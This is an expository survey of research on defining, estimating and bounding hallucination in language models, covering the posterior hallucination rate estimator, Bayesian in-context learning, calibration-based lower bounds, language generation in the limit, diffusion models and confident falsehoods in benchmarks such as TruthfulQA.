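A language model supplies probabilities for answers, but no list of mechanisms and no posterior over them. Jesson and colleagues get around this by having the model extend its own prompt. For a question x and a prompt with n real examples, their estimator runs as follows:

1. Sample a new question and answer from the model and add the pair to the prompt. Repeat this until the prompt holds N examples, of which N − n are imagined.
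2. Sample K answers to x using the extended prompt, and record the log-probability of each one. The ε-quantile of these K numbers is the cut-off.
3. Return to the original prompt and sample K answers to x from that.
4. Compute the log-probability of each of these answers under the extended prompt. The share that falls below the cut-off estimates the THR for one possible mechanism.
5. Repeat the whole procedure M times with fresh imagined examples, and average the M shares. This average is the estimated PHR.

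The procedure requires no answer key, but it requires access to the model's log-probabilities and a lot of computation. With M = 10 and K = 50, assessing one question takes 1,000 sampled answers.

Doob's theorem, a 1949 result in probability theory, justifies using the extended prompt in place of a mechanism. Suppose we draw a mechanism from the prior and generate more and more examples from it. Under general conditions, the posterior expectation of any quantity that depends on the mechanism converges, with probability 1, to that quantity's value for the mechanism we drew. An infinite series of examples therefore carries as much information about the quantity as the mechanism itself. Sampling examples sequentially from a posterior predictive is also equivalent to drawing a mechanism from the posterior and generating examples from it. Jesson and colleagues use these facts to prove that the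 PHR can be written using only predictive distributions, with an infinite series of imagined examples in place of f.

In practice they make three approximations. They use a limited number of samples, a limited number of imagined examples, and the language model's distribution in place of the true posterior predictive.

In the three-answer task, the accuracy of the last approximation depends on the number of imagined examples. Suppose every example repeats the same question. About 80% of long imagined series will consist mostly of a, which gives the likely set of f1 and a share of 0.22. The other 20% will consist mostly of b, which gives a share of 0.79, so the average approaches the correct 0.334. With only one imagined example, the exact result is 0.17, about half the true PHR, because a single b is not enough to remove a from the likely set. With two, the result is 0.32.

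### Tests with known functions

To compare the estimator with a known THR, Jesson and colleagues trained a model from scratch on sequences of points. Each sequence consisted of noisy points along a curve defined by a randomly initialised neural network. They then tested the model on 200 new random functions, with ε = 0.05 and 100 imagined examples per run. Because they had generated the functions themselves, they could compute the THR directly.

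Both rates fell as the prompt gained examples. The PHR matched the THR closely with few examples, but with more examples it tended to underestimate the THR and predicted it less accurately. Changing the number of samples and imagined examples did not remove the gap in Jesson and colleagues' initial experiments. They suggest that the gap arose because the model had not learned the true distribution perfectly and because the PHR and THR are different quantities even when the estimate is exact.

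The PHR can be higher or lower than the THR for any one function. But the PHR is the expected THR, so the differences should average out to zero if the test functions come from the same prior as the training functions and the model is exactly Bayesian. A PHR that is too low on average therefore points to an error in the model or the estimator. Jesson and colleagues also tested straight lines and cubic curves, for which they could calculate the PHR almost exactly, and their estimates were close. However, those prompts contained only one, two or eight examples, so this result is weak evidence about the long prompts, where the gap between the PHR and the THR was widest.

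### Tests on language tasks, and why ε had to change

In language tasks f* is unknown, so Jesson and colleagues compared the PHR with two substitutes. The error rate is the share of sampled labels that differ from the label in the dataset. The model hallucination rate (MHR) replaces f* with the same language model given additional real examples. It is the probability that an answer sampled without those examples falls outside the likely set computed with them.

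They ran Llama-2-7B on six classification tasks, with 2 to 32 real examples in the prompt and five imagined ones. In three of the tasks, the model judges whether a film review is positive (SST2), judges whether a sentence is subjective (Subjectivity), or identifies the topic of a news story (AG News). In the other three, it judges whether two medical questions are similar (Medical QP), whether one text implies another (RTE), or whether a sentence still follows from the original after a noun replaces an ambiguous pronoun (WNLI).

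With ε = 0.05, the PHR tracked the MHR on all six tasks. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the same model produces both rates. They agreed even on WNLI, where Llama-2-7B did little better than chance. The agreement suggests that imagined examples affect the model's predictions in much the same way as real ones, but it doesn't show that the predictions are right.

To predict the error rate, Jesson and colleagues raised ε to 0.75, explaining that a strict focus on correctness requires a likely set that contains only very probable answers. Suppose a mechanism labels a film review "positive" with probability 0.9 and "negative" with probability 0.1. At ε = 0.05, the likely set includes both labels, since the probability of "negative" is above 0.05. Neither label is then a hallucination, even if the dataset accepts only "positive". At ε = 0.75, the likely set contains only "positive".

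More generally, ε = 0.75 reduces the likely set to the single most probable label whenever that label has a probability above 0.25. In a task with no more than four labels, this always holds unless labels tie for first place. The PHR then estimates how often the model fails to give the label that is most probable under the mechanism, which is close to an error rate if that label is correct.

The same setting would not make sense for an open-ended task. If a mechanism spreads its probability over thousands of acceptable sentences, and some are slightly more probable than others, ε = 0.75 can count sentences that make up almost three quarters of its output as hallucinations. A user therefore has to know in advance whether a task has one right answer or many. Jesson and colleagues also brought their definition close to an output-level one when they raised ε for the classification tasks, because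 at that setting any answer except the favoured label counts as a hallucination.

For Llama-2-7B at ε = 0.75, the PHR followed the error rate closely on SST2, Subjectivity and AG News. It diverged on Medical QP, RTE and WNLI, where the model performed close to chance. Jesson and colleagues attribute the divergence to a poor match between the model's distribution and the true posterior predictive. If a model cannot do a task, the examples it generates will contain wrong labels, and its answers may agree with those labels. For Gemma-2-9B, the PHR followed the error rate on every task except WNLI. Jesson and colleagues were surprised that it did so on Medical QP, where Gemma was also close to chance.

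They say the PHR covers hallucinations that arise because the prompt has too few relevant examples, not those that arise because the model lacks the ability to do the task. A low PHR is therefore reassuring only if the user has another reason to believe the model can do the task. *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) offers a test for this that uses real examples held back from the prompt. The model generates artificial datasets, and the test measures how often they fit the model's predictions no better than the real examples do. If this is rare, the real examples are unlike the data the model generates, and the test predicts that the model cannot do the task. With Llama-2-7B, the recommended version of the test distinguished SST2 and AG News from RTE and Medical QP better than chance at every significance level tried.

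### Do language models behave like Bayesian predictors?

When a model adds imagined examples to its own prompt, it gains no information about the world. A Bayesian predictor's average prediction after imagined examples must therefore equal its prediction before them. This is called the martingale property. In the three-answer task, the probability of answer a starts at 0.78. An imagined example with answer a raises it to 0.965, one with answer b lowers it to 0.092, and one with answer c leaves it unchanged. These examples occur with probabilities of 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01, so the weighted average is 0.78.

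If the property fails, the PHR estimator draws mechanisms in the wrong proportions. For example, if drift led 90% of the imagined series to f1 instead of 80%, the estimate in the three-answer task would be 0.277 instead of 0.334.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the property on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models. In one experiment, they gave each model 50 flips of a simulated biased coin and had it generate more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over 25 further flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but deviations were more frequent over 100 further flips. In a second experiment, which used normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. In a third, which used short texts about symptoms and disease, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated. Falck and colleagues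 also found that uncertainty shrank too slowly with added evidence in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

They acknowledge that their small, synthetic datasets differ from ordinary language tasks, and they expect small errors to accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step has about a 5% chance of doing so at least once over five steps, and about a 63% chance over 100.

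Jesson and colleagues reply that these tests are stringent, and that a Bayesian view of in-context learning is useful even though models don't satisfy it exactly. Their results on SST2, Subjectivity and AG News support this, since an approximation can be good enough to predict an error rate. But they accept that departures from Bayesian behaviour can make the PHR inaccurate, and leave it to future work to establish when.

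Doob's theorem suggests that the estimator should use long imagined series, but Falck and colleagues found that models drift more over long ones. Jesson and colleagues used only five imagined examples in their language experiments. When they doubled this to ten on SST2 and changed nothing else, the average error of the PHR rose slightly, from 0.039 to 0.045 against the MHR and from 0.041 to 0.045 against the error rate. The theorem suggests that the error should fall instead, but a rise this small on one dataset is weak evidence of drift.

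Later researchers have looked for the source of the deviations. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, also used biased coins, and found that models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires but often started from poor priors. If that holds generally, the PHR may describe a model's uncertainty accurately and still be wrong about the world, because it averages over mechanisms using the model's own prior. A model that starts nearly certain of a false mechanism will have a low PHR until the prompt supplies enough evidence against it. The order of the examples is another source. According to its summary, the later study *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) found that models behave in a Bayesian way only on average over different orderings of the context.

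The drift doesn't always grow with length. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one prompt. The average probabilities of the options shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with five independently sampled answers greatly reduced the early shift. *Position* (2025), a paper on networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction, describes a similar pattern, with small violations in the first few steps and stability afterward. This is the reverse of Falck and colleagues' finding on coin flips, where short series were safer. Kim and colleagues caution that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it. Still, their result and Falck and colleagues' together mean that no single length of imagined series is safe for every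 task.

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer without reasoning first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested newer models. One of their environments, ProteinWorld, uses invented classes of proteins and laboratory measurements so that a model cannot rely on memory. They give the model a prior and compare its probabilities with the exact posterior after each measurement. Models without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten data points. When they could run code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

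This result refutes the strongest general claim, that language models cannot do Bayesian inference in context. It gives less support to the PHR estimator, which relies on the frequencies of sampled answers and imagined examples. In the three-answer task, a reasoning model could correctly report a probability of 0.78 for a but answer a every time, so its answers would not follow the posterior predictive. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems that coordinate AI agents, concludes from the conflicting studies that Bayesian behaviour can depend on the training data and the prompt. Anyone using the PHR should therefore check the martingale property for the particular model, prompt format and length of imagined series. *Martingale Score* (2025) offers a related check for models that reason in text. It measures whether a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which reasoning will change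 that belief, which should be impossible for a Bayesian.

### Questions without worked examples

Jesson and colleagues tested the estimator on language tasks whose labels can be identified from their first token. Many hallucinations occur in answers to factual questions asked without worked examples, where it can fail badly even if the model is perfectly Bayesian.

Suppose the question is Adam Kalai's birthday, and the model has no information about it. The imagined examples might be other people's birthdays, which would show the expected format but contain no information about Kalai's. The extended prompt would therefore still give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. All the dates would have the same log-probability, so none would fall below the cut-off, and the estimated hallucination rate would be zero, although the true PHR is 364/365. If the probabilities were slightly uneven,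 the estimate would be at most about 5% at ε = 0.05. The theorem still holds, because an infinite series of examples would eventually include Kalai's own birthday, but a series of five or even 100 almost certainly would not.

One remedy, used by Kim and colleagues, is to have the model repeat the same question in the examples it generates. If the first generated answer is 3 October, a Bayesian predictor that treats it as a true example will give 3 October from then on. The likely set then contains only that date, and a fresh sample from the original prompt misses it with probability 364/365, as it should. But the estimate now depends on the model treating a made-up answer as true. If the model samples a new date each time regardless of the earlier answer, the estimate returns to nearly zero.

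## Definitions based on the training distribution, and why calibrated models produce falsehoods

Jesson and colleagues judge an answer by the mechanism behind a single task. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) instead judge a model's statements by the distribution its training documents came from. They proved that a model calibrated to this distribution must state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if every training document is true.

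### Facts as statements the distribution can produce

Kalai and Vempala assume a fixed distribution of documents, each of which states at most one "factoid", a plausible piece of information that may be true or false, such as that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. The probability that a random document states factoid y is p(y), and the probability that the model states it when generating text without a prompt is g(y). The facts, F, are the factoids for which p(y) is above zero. All other factoids are hallucinations, H, and the hallucination rate, g(H), is the total probability that the model assigns to them. In Jesson and colleagues' terms, F is the smallest likely set at ε = 0 when the document distribution is treated as the true mechanism.

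Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this framework has no semantic notion of truth. If the documents come from Wikipedia, any statement in Wikipedia is a fact and any other statement is a hallucination. The misprinted "12 May" for the actor born on 21 May would count as a fact, and the real date would be a hallucination if it appeared in no document. Kalai and Vempala rule out such cases by assuming that the documents contain only truths and that every truth has some chance of appearing. They add that the same results hold if F is any set of true statements, though this requires extra notation. Their bound therefore doesn't depend on equating truth with the contents of the documents.

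### Missing mass, calibration and the lower bound

The missing mass, p(U), is the probability that the next document states a fact in U, the set of facts absent from the training data. Computing it exactly requires knowing p, but the Good–Turing estimator, published in 1953, approximates it by the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. Kalai and Vempala call such facts monofacts. Suppose ten documents state one fact three times, two facts twice each and three facts once each. The monofact rate is 3/10. If we remove one document at random, the chance that its fact is missing from the other nine is also 3/10. Adding an eleventh document to the ten is nearly the same situation, so the chance that it states a new fact is about 3/10.

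Kalai and Vempala define calibration by grouping factoids to which the model assigns the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group has the same total probability under g as under p. Miscalibration is the distance between g and a distribution that spreads p's total for each group evenly within that group. They apply this to factoids because a model can be calibrated on single tokens and still produce mostly gibberish, as happened with old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two.

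Suppose a million training documents contain facts that make up 80% of p, and a model reproduces each of these facts with the right probability. The other 20% of p belongs to the million true statements, out of a trillion unseen statements, that the training data missed. If the model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, it might spread its remaining 20% evenly over the trillion. It would then be perfectly calibrated, because it gives the unseen statements a total probability of 20%, as p does. But only one in a million of them is true, so almost all of that 20% is hallucination, and the model states a falsehood about a fifth of the time.

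Kalai and Vempala's bound holds with probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. In the example, with two million facts in total and a monofact rate of 20%, the last two terms subtract about 0.06 and 0.7 percentage points, so the hallucination rate must be at least 19.2%. The proof relies on these assumptions:

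- The training documents are independent draws from one distribution that doesn't change.
- Each document states at most one factoid, and only true ones.
- Falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.
- Given the training data, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true ("regular facts").
- Given the training data, every unseen factoid has the same expected probability of appearing in a future document ("regular probabilities").

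The regular-facts assumption ensures that most of the probability a model places on unseen statements goes to falsehoods. The regular-probabilities assumption rules out cases where the missing mass is concentrated in a few unseen facts. In such cases, a calibrated model could group those facts with ones it has seen and give unseen statements much less probability than the missing mass.

Kalai and Vempala show that the bound cannot be much higher by describing a nearly calibrated algorithm whose hallucination rate is at most the monofact rate. The algorithm states a random unseen factoid with probability equal to the monofact rate, and otherwise repeats a random fact from the training data. It would be a terrible language model, so a model can be nearly calibrated without being good. A model that gives every factoid the same probability is perfectly calibrated, but almost everything it states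 is false.

The hallucination rate depends on the type of fact. If half of all posts about lunches appear exactly once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Book and article titles usually appear in many places, because authors publicise their work, so the bound does not predict that models will invent references. Models have often invented them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a cause. They see no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the result makes it possible to estimate the hallucination rate from simple statistics of the training data, if the model is well enough calibrated. But calibration on facts is often infeasible to measure, because one fact can be worded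 in so many ways.

### Any probability on unseen statements

Could a model avoid hallucination by giving up calibration? Das and Srivastava answer this using a simpler quantity, the innovation rate g(U), which is the total probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. If the training data are true, every hallucination is an innovation. They prove that the converse nearly holds. Let K be the largest possible number of facts. If g(U) is above zero, then under regular facts

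Pr[g(H) > 0 | training data] ≥ 1 − K/|U|

The proof takes one unseen statement to which the model gives nonzero probability. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and at most K of them are true, so this one is true with probability at most K/|U|. With two million facts and a trillion unseen statements, it is false with probability at least 99.9998%.

This alone means only that the hallucination rate is above zero, and it could still be negligible. A second theorem implies that, in the same example, hallucination makes up at least 99.98% of the innovation rate with probability of at least 99%.

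Kalai and Vempala's argument requires both calibration and substantial missing mass. Das and Srivastava show that a calibrated model must innovate, or produce outputs beyond its training data, if there is any missing mass. They also show that innovation is enough to cause hallucination, even without calibration. An overconfident, badly calibrated model will therefore also hallucinate unless it only repeats its training data.

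Das and Srivastava also drop the assumption of regular probabilities. Without that assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound has an error term that grows with the training set, and in the example the bound becomes useless at about 500,000 documents. The bound from innovation doesn't depend on the number of documents, so collecting more of them doesn't lower it if the model keeps innovating. However, when Das and Srivastava convert their result back into missing mass, they have to divide by K + 1. The 20% of missing mass then guarantees a hallucination rate of only about one in ten million. Their result is much more useful to someone who can measure innovation directly, which requires access to the training data.

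They tested the idea on n-gram models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. These models predict each word from the few words before it. The innovation rate closely tracked the share of outputs that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided whether a text could be a review, which tests coherence more than truth.

When applied to large models, the argument also works only if a "statement" means a piece of information, whatever its wording. A chatbot's longer answers rarely repeat a training document word for word, so its innovation rate would be close to 100% if every new string counted. But many of those strings reword facts from the training data, and a rewording of a known fact is far more likely to be true than a random unseen claim.

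### Reducing generation to "is this response valid?"

In their 2025 preprint and its 2026 version in *Nature*, Kalai, Vempala and colleagues state the central inequality without the earlier assumption that unseen statements are alike. They divide the plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume only that the training distribution p gives errors zero probability. The model's distribution is p̂, and its error rate, err, is p̂(E).

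They then set the model a second task, to classify texts as valid or not. The test is a 50/50 mixture. Half of its examples come from p and are valid, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. To use a language model as the classifier, they label a text x "valid" if p̂(x) > 1/|E| and "error" otherwise. The threshold is a natural one, because each error has probability 1/|E| in the error half of the test. The rule therefore accepts a text if the model would produce it more often than a random generator of errors would. If err_iiv is the share of the test that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

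err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to the texts above the threshold.

The proof handles the two kinds of classification mistake separately:

1. Errors above the threshold: the classifier wrongly accepts these. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. So these texts contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
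2. Valid texts below the threshold: the classifier wrongly rejects these. Doubling their share of the test gives p's total probability below the threshold, and the model's total there is the same to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of the model's total can be on valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be on errors.

Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

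The unknown birthday shows how tight the inequality can be. Let V contain only the true date and E the other 364, and suppose the model gives every date a probability of 1/365. The classifier rejects every date, including the true one, because 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364. It gets half the test wrong, so err_iiv is 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The inequality gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%. If the model had learned the date and always gave it, the classifier would make no mistakes and the lower bound would fall below zero.

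Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor and rescale. At a factor of 1, the training loss changes with the factor at a rate equal to δ. If δ is not zero, some such adjustment would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ unless that is also the reply throughout its training data.

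Later training can also increase δ, which allows a lower error rate. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero, although benchmarks that reward guessing discourage this.

The inequality also covers errors that arise because a model is too simple for the pattern, not because facts are rare. Suppose a trigram model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". It predicts the next word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both prompts, so it gives both the same distribution. If the prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

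### The singleton rate and the 20% birthday case

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound similar to the 2024 one, but with prompts and abstentions. Each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of all the others, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. A singleton is a question that the N training examples answer exactly once, not counting abstentions. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. The proof by Kalai and colleagues has three main steps:

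1. By the Good–Turing argument, sr is close to the probability that a new example answers a question that the training data never answered.
2. The training data contain no information about the answers to those questions, so we can imagine that somebody draws the answers after training has ended. Whatever labels the classifier gives to the candidates, it will then, on average, get half of the test wrong on these questions. If it rejects every candidate, for example, it misses all the correct answers and catches all the errors.
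3. So err_iiv is at least about sr/2, and the factor of 2 in the inequality brings the bound back to sr.

With the correction terms, the result holds with probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and 2 is the number of valid replies (the right answer and "I don't know").

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, but this figure leaves out the bound's correction terms. With 100 million training examples, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so the bound is about 18% minus δ. With one million examples, it is only 7.7% minus δ. A perfectly calibrated algorithm comes close to the bound for 100 million examples, with an error rate of at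 most about 20.1%. It memorises every answer it has seen and otherwise guesses uniformly, abstaining as often as the training distribution does.

The 20% estimates how often questions will be about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. It is not the failure rate for people whose birthdays appeared once, because the matching algorithm stores all of those birthdays and errs only on the ones that never appeared. The rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If 20 people appear once each and eight celebrities appear ten times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 28 people are singletons. The bound therefore applies to questions that arrive in the same proportions as in the training data. A user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect a higher error rate.

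### Tests on films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2024 bound by varying how often facts repeat in training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose as well. Miao and Kearns didn't check the inequality strictly, but treated the theory as a guide to the direction of effects. They found that the exact coefficients varied a lot between types of model and data.

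They then fine-tuned four small language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. Lower monofact rates again led to less hallucination. They also deliberately made some models less calibrated by repeating a few training examples. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, while accuracy on prompted questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but hallucination remained high.

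The timing of repetition had opposite effects in the two families. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The 40% figure is therefore a weak guide to current chatbots, most of which are closer to GPT-2 in design. The experiments support the claim that rare facts and calibration affect hallucination, but not any particular formula for predicting its rate.

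Miao and Kearns think repetition works by moving probability from the uncertain tail of the distribution to well-learned facts. They warn that a model trained with repetition may bring up the repeated facts too often. Reducing falsehoods this way may therefore also make the model's output less varied.

### Breadth against validity

Researchers have studied this trade-off in an abstract setting called language generation in the limit. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, 2024) recounts that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced the setting and found an algorithm that works for any countable collection of candidate languages. The algorithm receives a growing number of strings from an unknown language in the collection. After some point, it outputs only new strings that belong to the language, so it no longer hallucinates. This is possible because the candidate languages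 have structure that regular facts would rule out.

For example, suppose each language consists of the multiples of some unknown whole number, and the examples so far are 12 and 18. The unknown number must divide both, so it is 1, 2, 3 or 6. The algorithm can safely output 30, which it has never seen. But if the number is 2, an algorithm that outputs only multiples of 6 will miss two thirds of the language. Adding 4 and 8 would increase its breadth, but both would be errors if the number is 3 or 6. Further examples will eventually determine the number, but in harder collections of languages the uncertainty never goes away.

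The main result of *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) is, informally, that a model that generates with breadth must hallucinate. This depends on how one defines breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure it as the share of the true language that the outputs cover in the long run. They found an algorithm that covers a positive share and still eventually stops making errors. Earlier algorithms could end up covering a share of zero, and it had seemed that validity might require this. Kalavasis adds that many notions of breadth become equally hard to achieve if the algorithm must also stop changing after a finite number of examples.

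Allowing a model to hallucinate more doesn't always increase its breadth, meaning the variety of its correct outputs. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes a collection for which even unlimited hallucination gives no improvement. For other collections, generation is impossible below a certain rate of hallucination. The trade-off between hallucination and breadth therefore depends on the collection.

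### Images and other continuous data

Generators of images raise a similar question, but no fact check applies to a picture of an imaginary hand. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, define hallucination by the density of the data distribution. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, hallucinates if its output x satisfies

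p_data(x) ≤ ε

At ε = 0, this is Kalai and Vempala's definition applied to images. A small positive ε is necessary for distributions such as the normal, whose density is never zero. The hallucination probability is the total probability the model assigns to the low-density region, which might include images of hands with six fingers.

Bhosale and colleagues divide all other outputs into memorised ones, which are close to a training image, and generalised ones, which are not. Their definition, unlike Das and Srivastava's theorem, gives no reason to expect most new outputs to be bad. A new image can still lie in a dense region, because similar images tend to have similar densities.

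In one experiment, a diffusion model trained on numbers clustered tightly around 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 sometimes produced numbers in the gaps. The proposed explanation involves the score, the slope of the log-density, which a diffusion model learns and follows as it removes noise. If the learned score is too smooth, the model assigns too much probability to the gaps between clusters. Stronger smoothing and smaller training sets both increased the number of hallucinations, and a training penalty on smoothness reduced them by up to about 25% on several image datasets.

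Any fixed cut-off on density, such as the ε in this definition, depends on the units of the data. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 changes every density and requires a new ε. The definition could also count an accurate picture of a real but rare condition, such as a hand with six fingers, as a hallucination.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?*, propose a definition for cases with several kinds of good output. A request for a picture of an animal might have the hidden states "cat" and "dog", each with its own distribution of suitable pictures. An output is a δ-hallucination if its probability or density is at most δ under every state. (This δ is a cut-off, unrelated to the miscalibration term above.)

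They prove that even an optimal estimator can δ-hallucinate. The estimator that minimises expected squared error returns the average of the possible outcomes, which may not itself be a plausible outcome. Suppose the correct output is a number that is equally likely to come from a normal distribution around −10 or one around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal estimate is 0, where the density is below 10⁻²² under both distributions.

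This is a real problem for systems that output an average, but a language model normally samples one answer. If "cat" and "dog" are both correct, the best prediction gives each a probability of 0.5, and either sample is correct. Liu, Hu and colleagues extend their theorem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, but the extended version concerns the vector of predicted probabilities, not a sampled answer. They also fine-tuned two Qwen models on 300 open-ended questions with two answers each, and found that the models' answers to a different test became slightly more similar, as strings of characters, to common wrong answers. For the smaller model, the similarity rose from 0.20 to about 0.25. This is evidence that a lower training loss doesn't guarantee better answers, but the experiment didn't measure δ-hallucination, so it doesn't show that the theorem applies to sampled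 answers.

### When unseen statements follow a pattern

Kalai and Vempala's bound, the step from innovation to hallucination and the singleton bound all treat unseen statements as indistinguishable. But real facts often follow patterns. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can correctly state what that person will eat tomorrow, even though no document mentions it. Kalai and Vempala allow for weak patterns by letting some unseen statements be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, which multiplies an error term in the bound by r. They acknowledge that very predictable eaters would make r so large that the bound would be useless.

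A weak pattern makes little difference if there are many possible answers. If a model has learned only that a birthday is in autumn, each of the 91 remaining dates is about four times as likely as before, but a guess among them is still wrong 99% of the time. The singleton bound fails for a different reason on yes-or-no questions. Each has only one wrong answer, so the correction 2/min|E_c| equals 2 and the bound is below zero, even though blind guesses are wrong half the time.

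The is-it-valid inequality doesn't need the assumption. It holds for any model and any error-free training distribution, but it implies a high error rate only if the classifier does badly. The classifier is bound to do badly on birthdays because they follow no pattern. With the trigram model, it does badly because the model's context is too short, and a better model would remove the error.

These proofs also assume that the model learns only from true examples. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce hallucination even while innovation continues. A calculator or an up-to-date database can provide this feedback by distinguishing true statements from false ones that the training data left equally likely.

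## Cases where the two kinds of definition disagree

The proofs about calibrated models assume that the training data contain no errors. Real training texts repeat many misconceptions, and a model that has learned them gives some falsehoods a high probability. An answer that states one of these falsehoods fails a fact check but passes a test based on the model's own probabilities.

### Confident falsehoods

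*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers with a high likelihood on the training distribution. It tests models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, including "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The largest version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass reflecting light. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access, and larger models were generally less truthful. Imitation would explain this, because a larger model matches its training texts more closely.

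Lin and colleagues selected just over half of the questions by trying drafts on GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently answered correctly. The 58% therefore doesn't show how often ordinary users would meet a misconception. The trend with size has also reversed. According to *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an update from the benchmark's creators, the most capable models now often score highest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level.

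A fact check counts "seven years of bad luck" as a hallucination when a model is asked what happens if you break a mirror. The posterior hallucination rate (PHR) can miss this error because it depends on the model's own posterior. Suppose the posterior gives probability 0.9 to a mechanism that allows only the superstition and 0.1 to one that allows only "nothing in particular happens". The PHR is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, but the model states the superstition 90% of the time.

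In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how common confident falsehoods are, counting a wrong answer as a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it was above its average confidence in correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 39.8% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia test, wrongly. Between 21% and 78% of those errors were delusions, depending on how confidence was measured. The highest figures came from asking the model to state its confidence, which is uninformative if a model claims to be sure of almost everything. A combination of three other measures gave 23%. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B answered only 24.7% of the questions wrongly, but delusions by the combined measure fell only from 9.0% of all questions to 8.4%.

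In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question and counted an error as self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer. Many self-consistent errors may not be common misconceptions. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A misconception widespread on the web should affect both models, although the larger one may have learned more of the correct answers.

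Samples can agree on a falsehood only if a single wrong answer has most of the probability, so an even spread over 364 wrong dates can't produce such agreement. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves this and reports that in practice, when the most probable answer was wrong, that answer typically had between two thirds and three quarters of the total probability of wrong answers.

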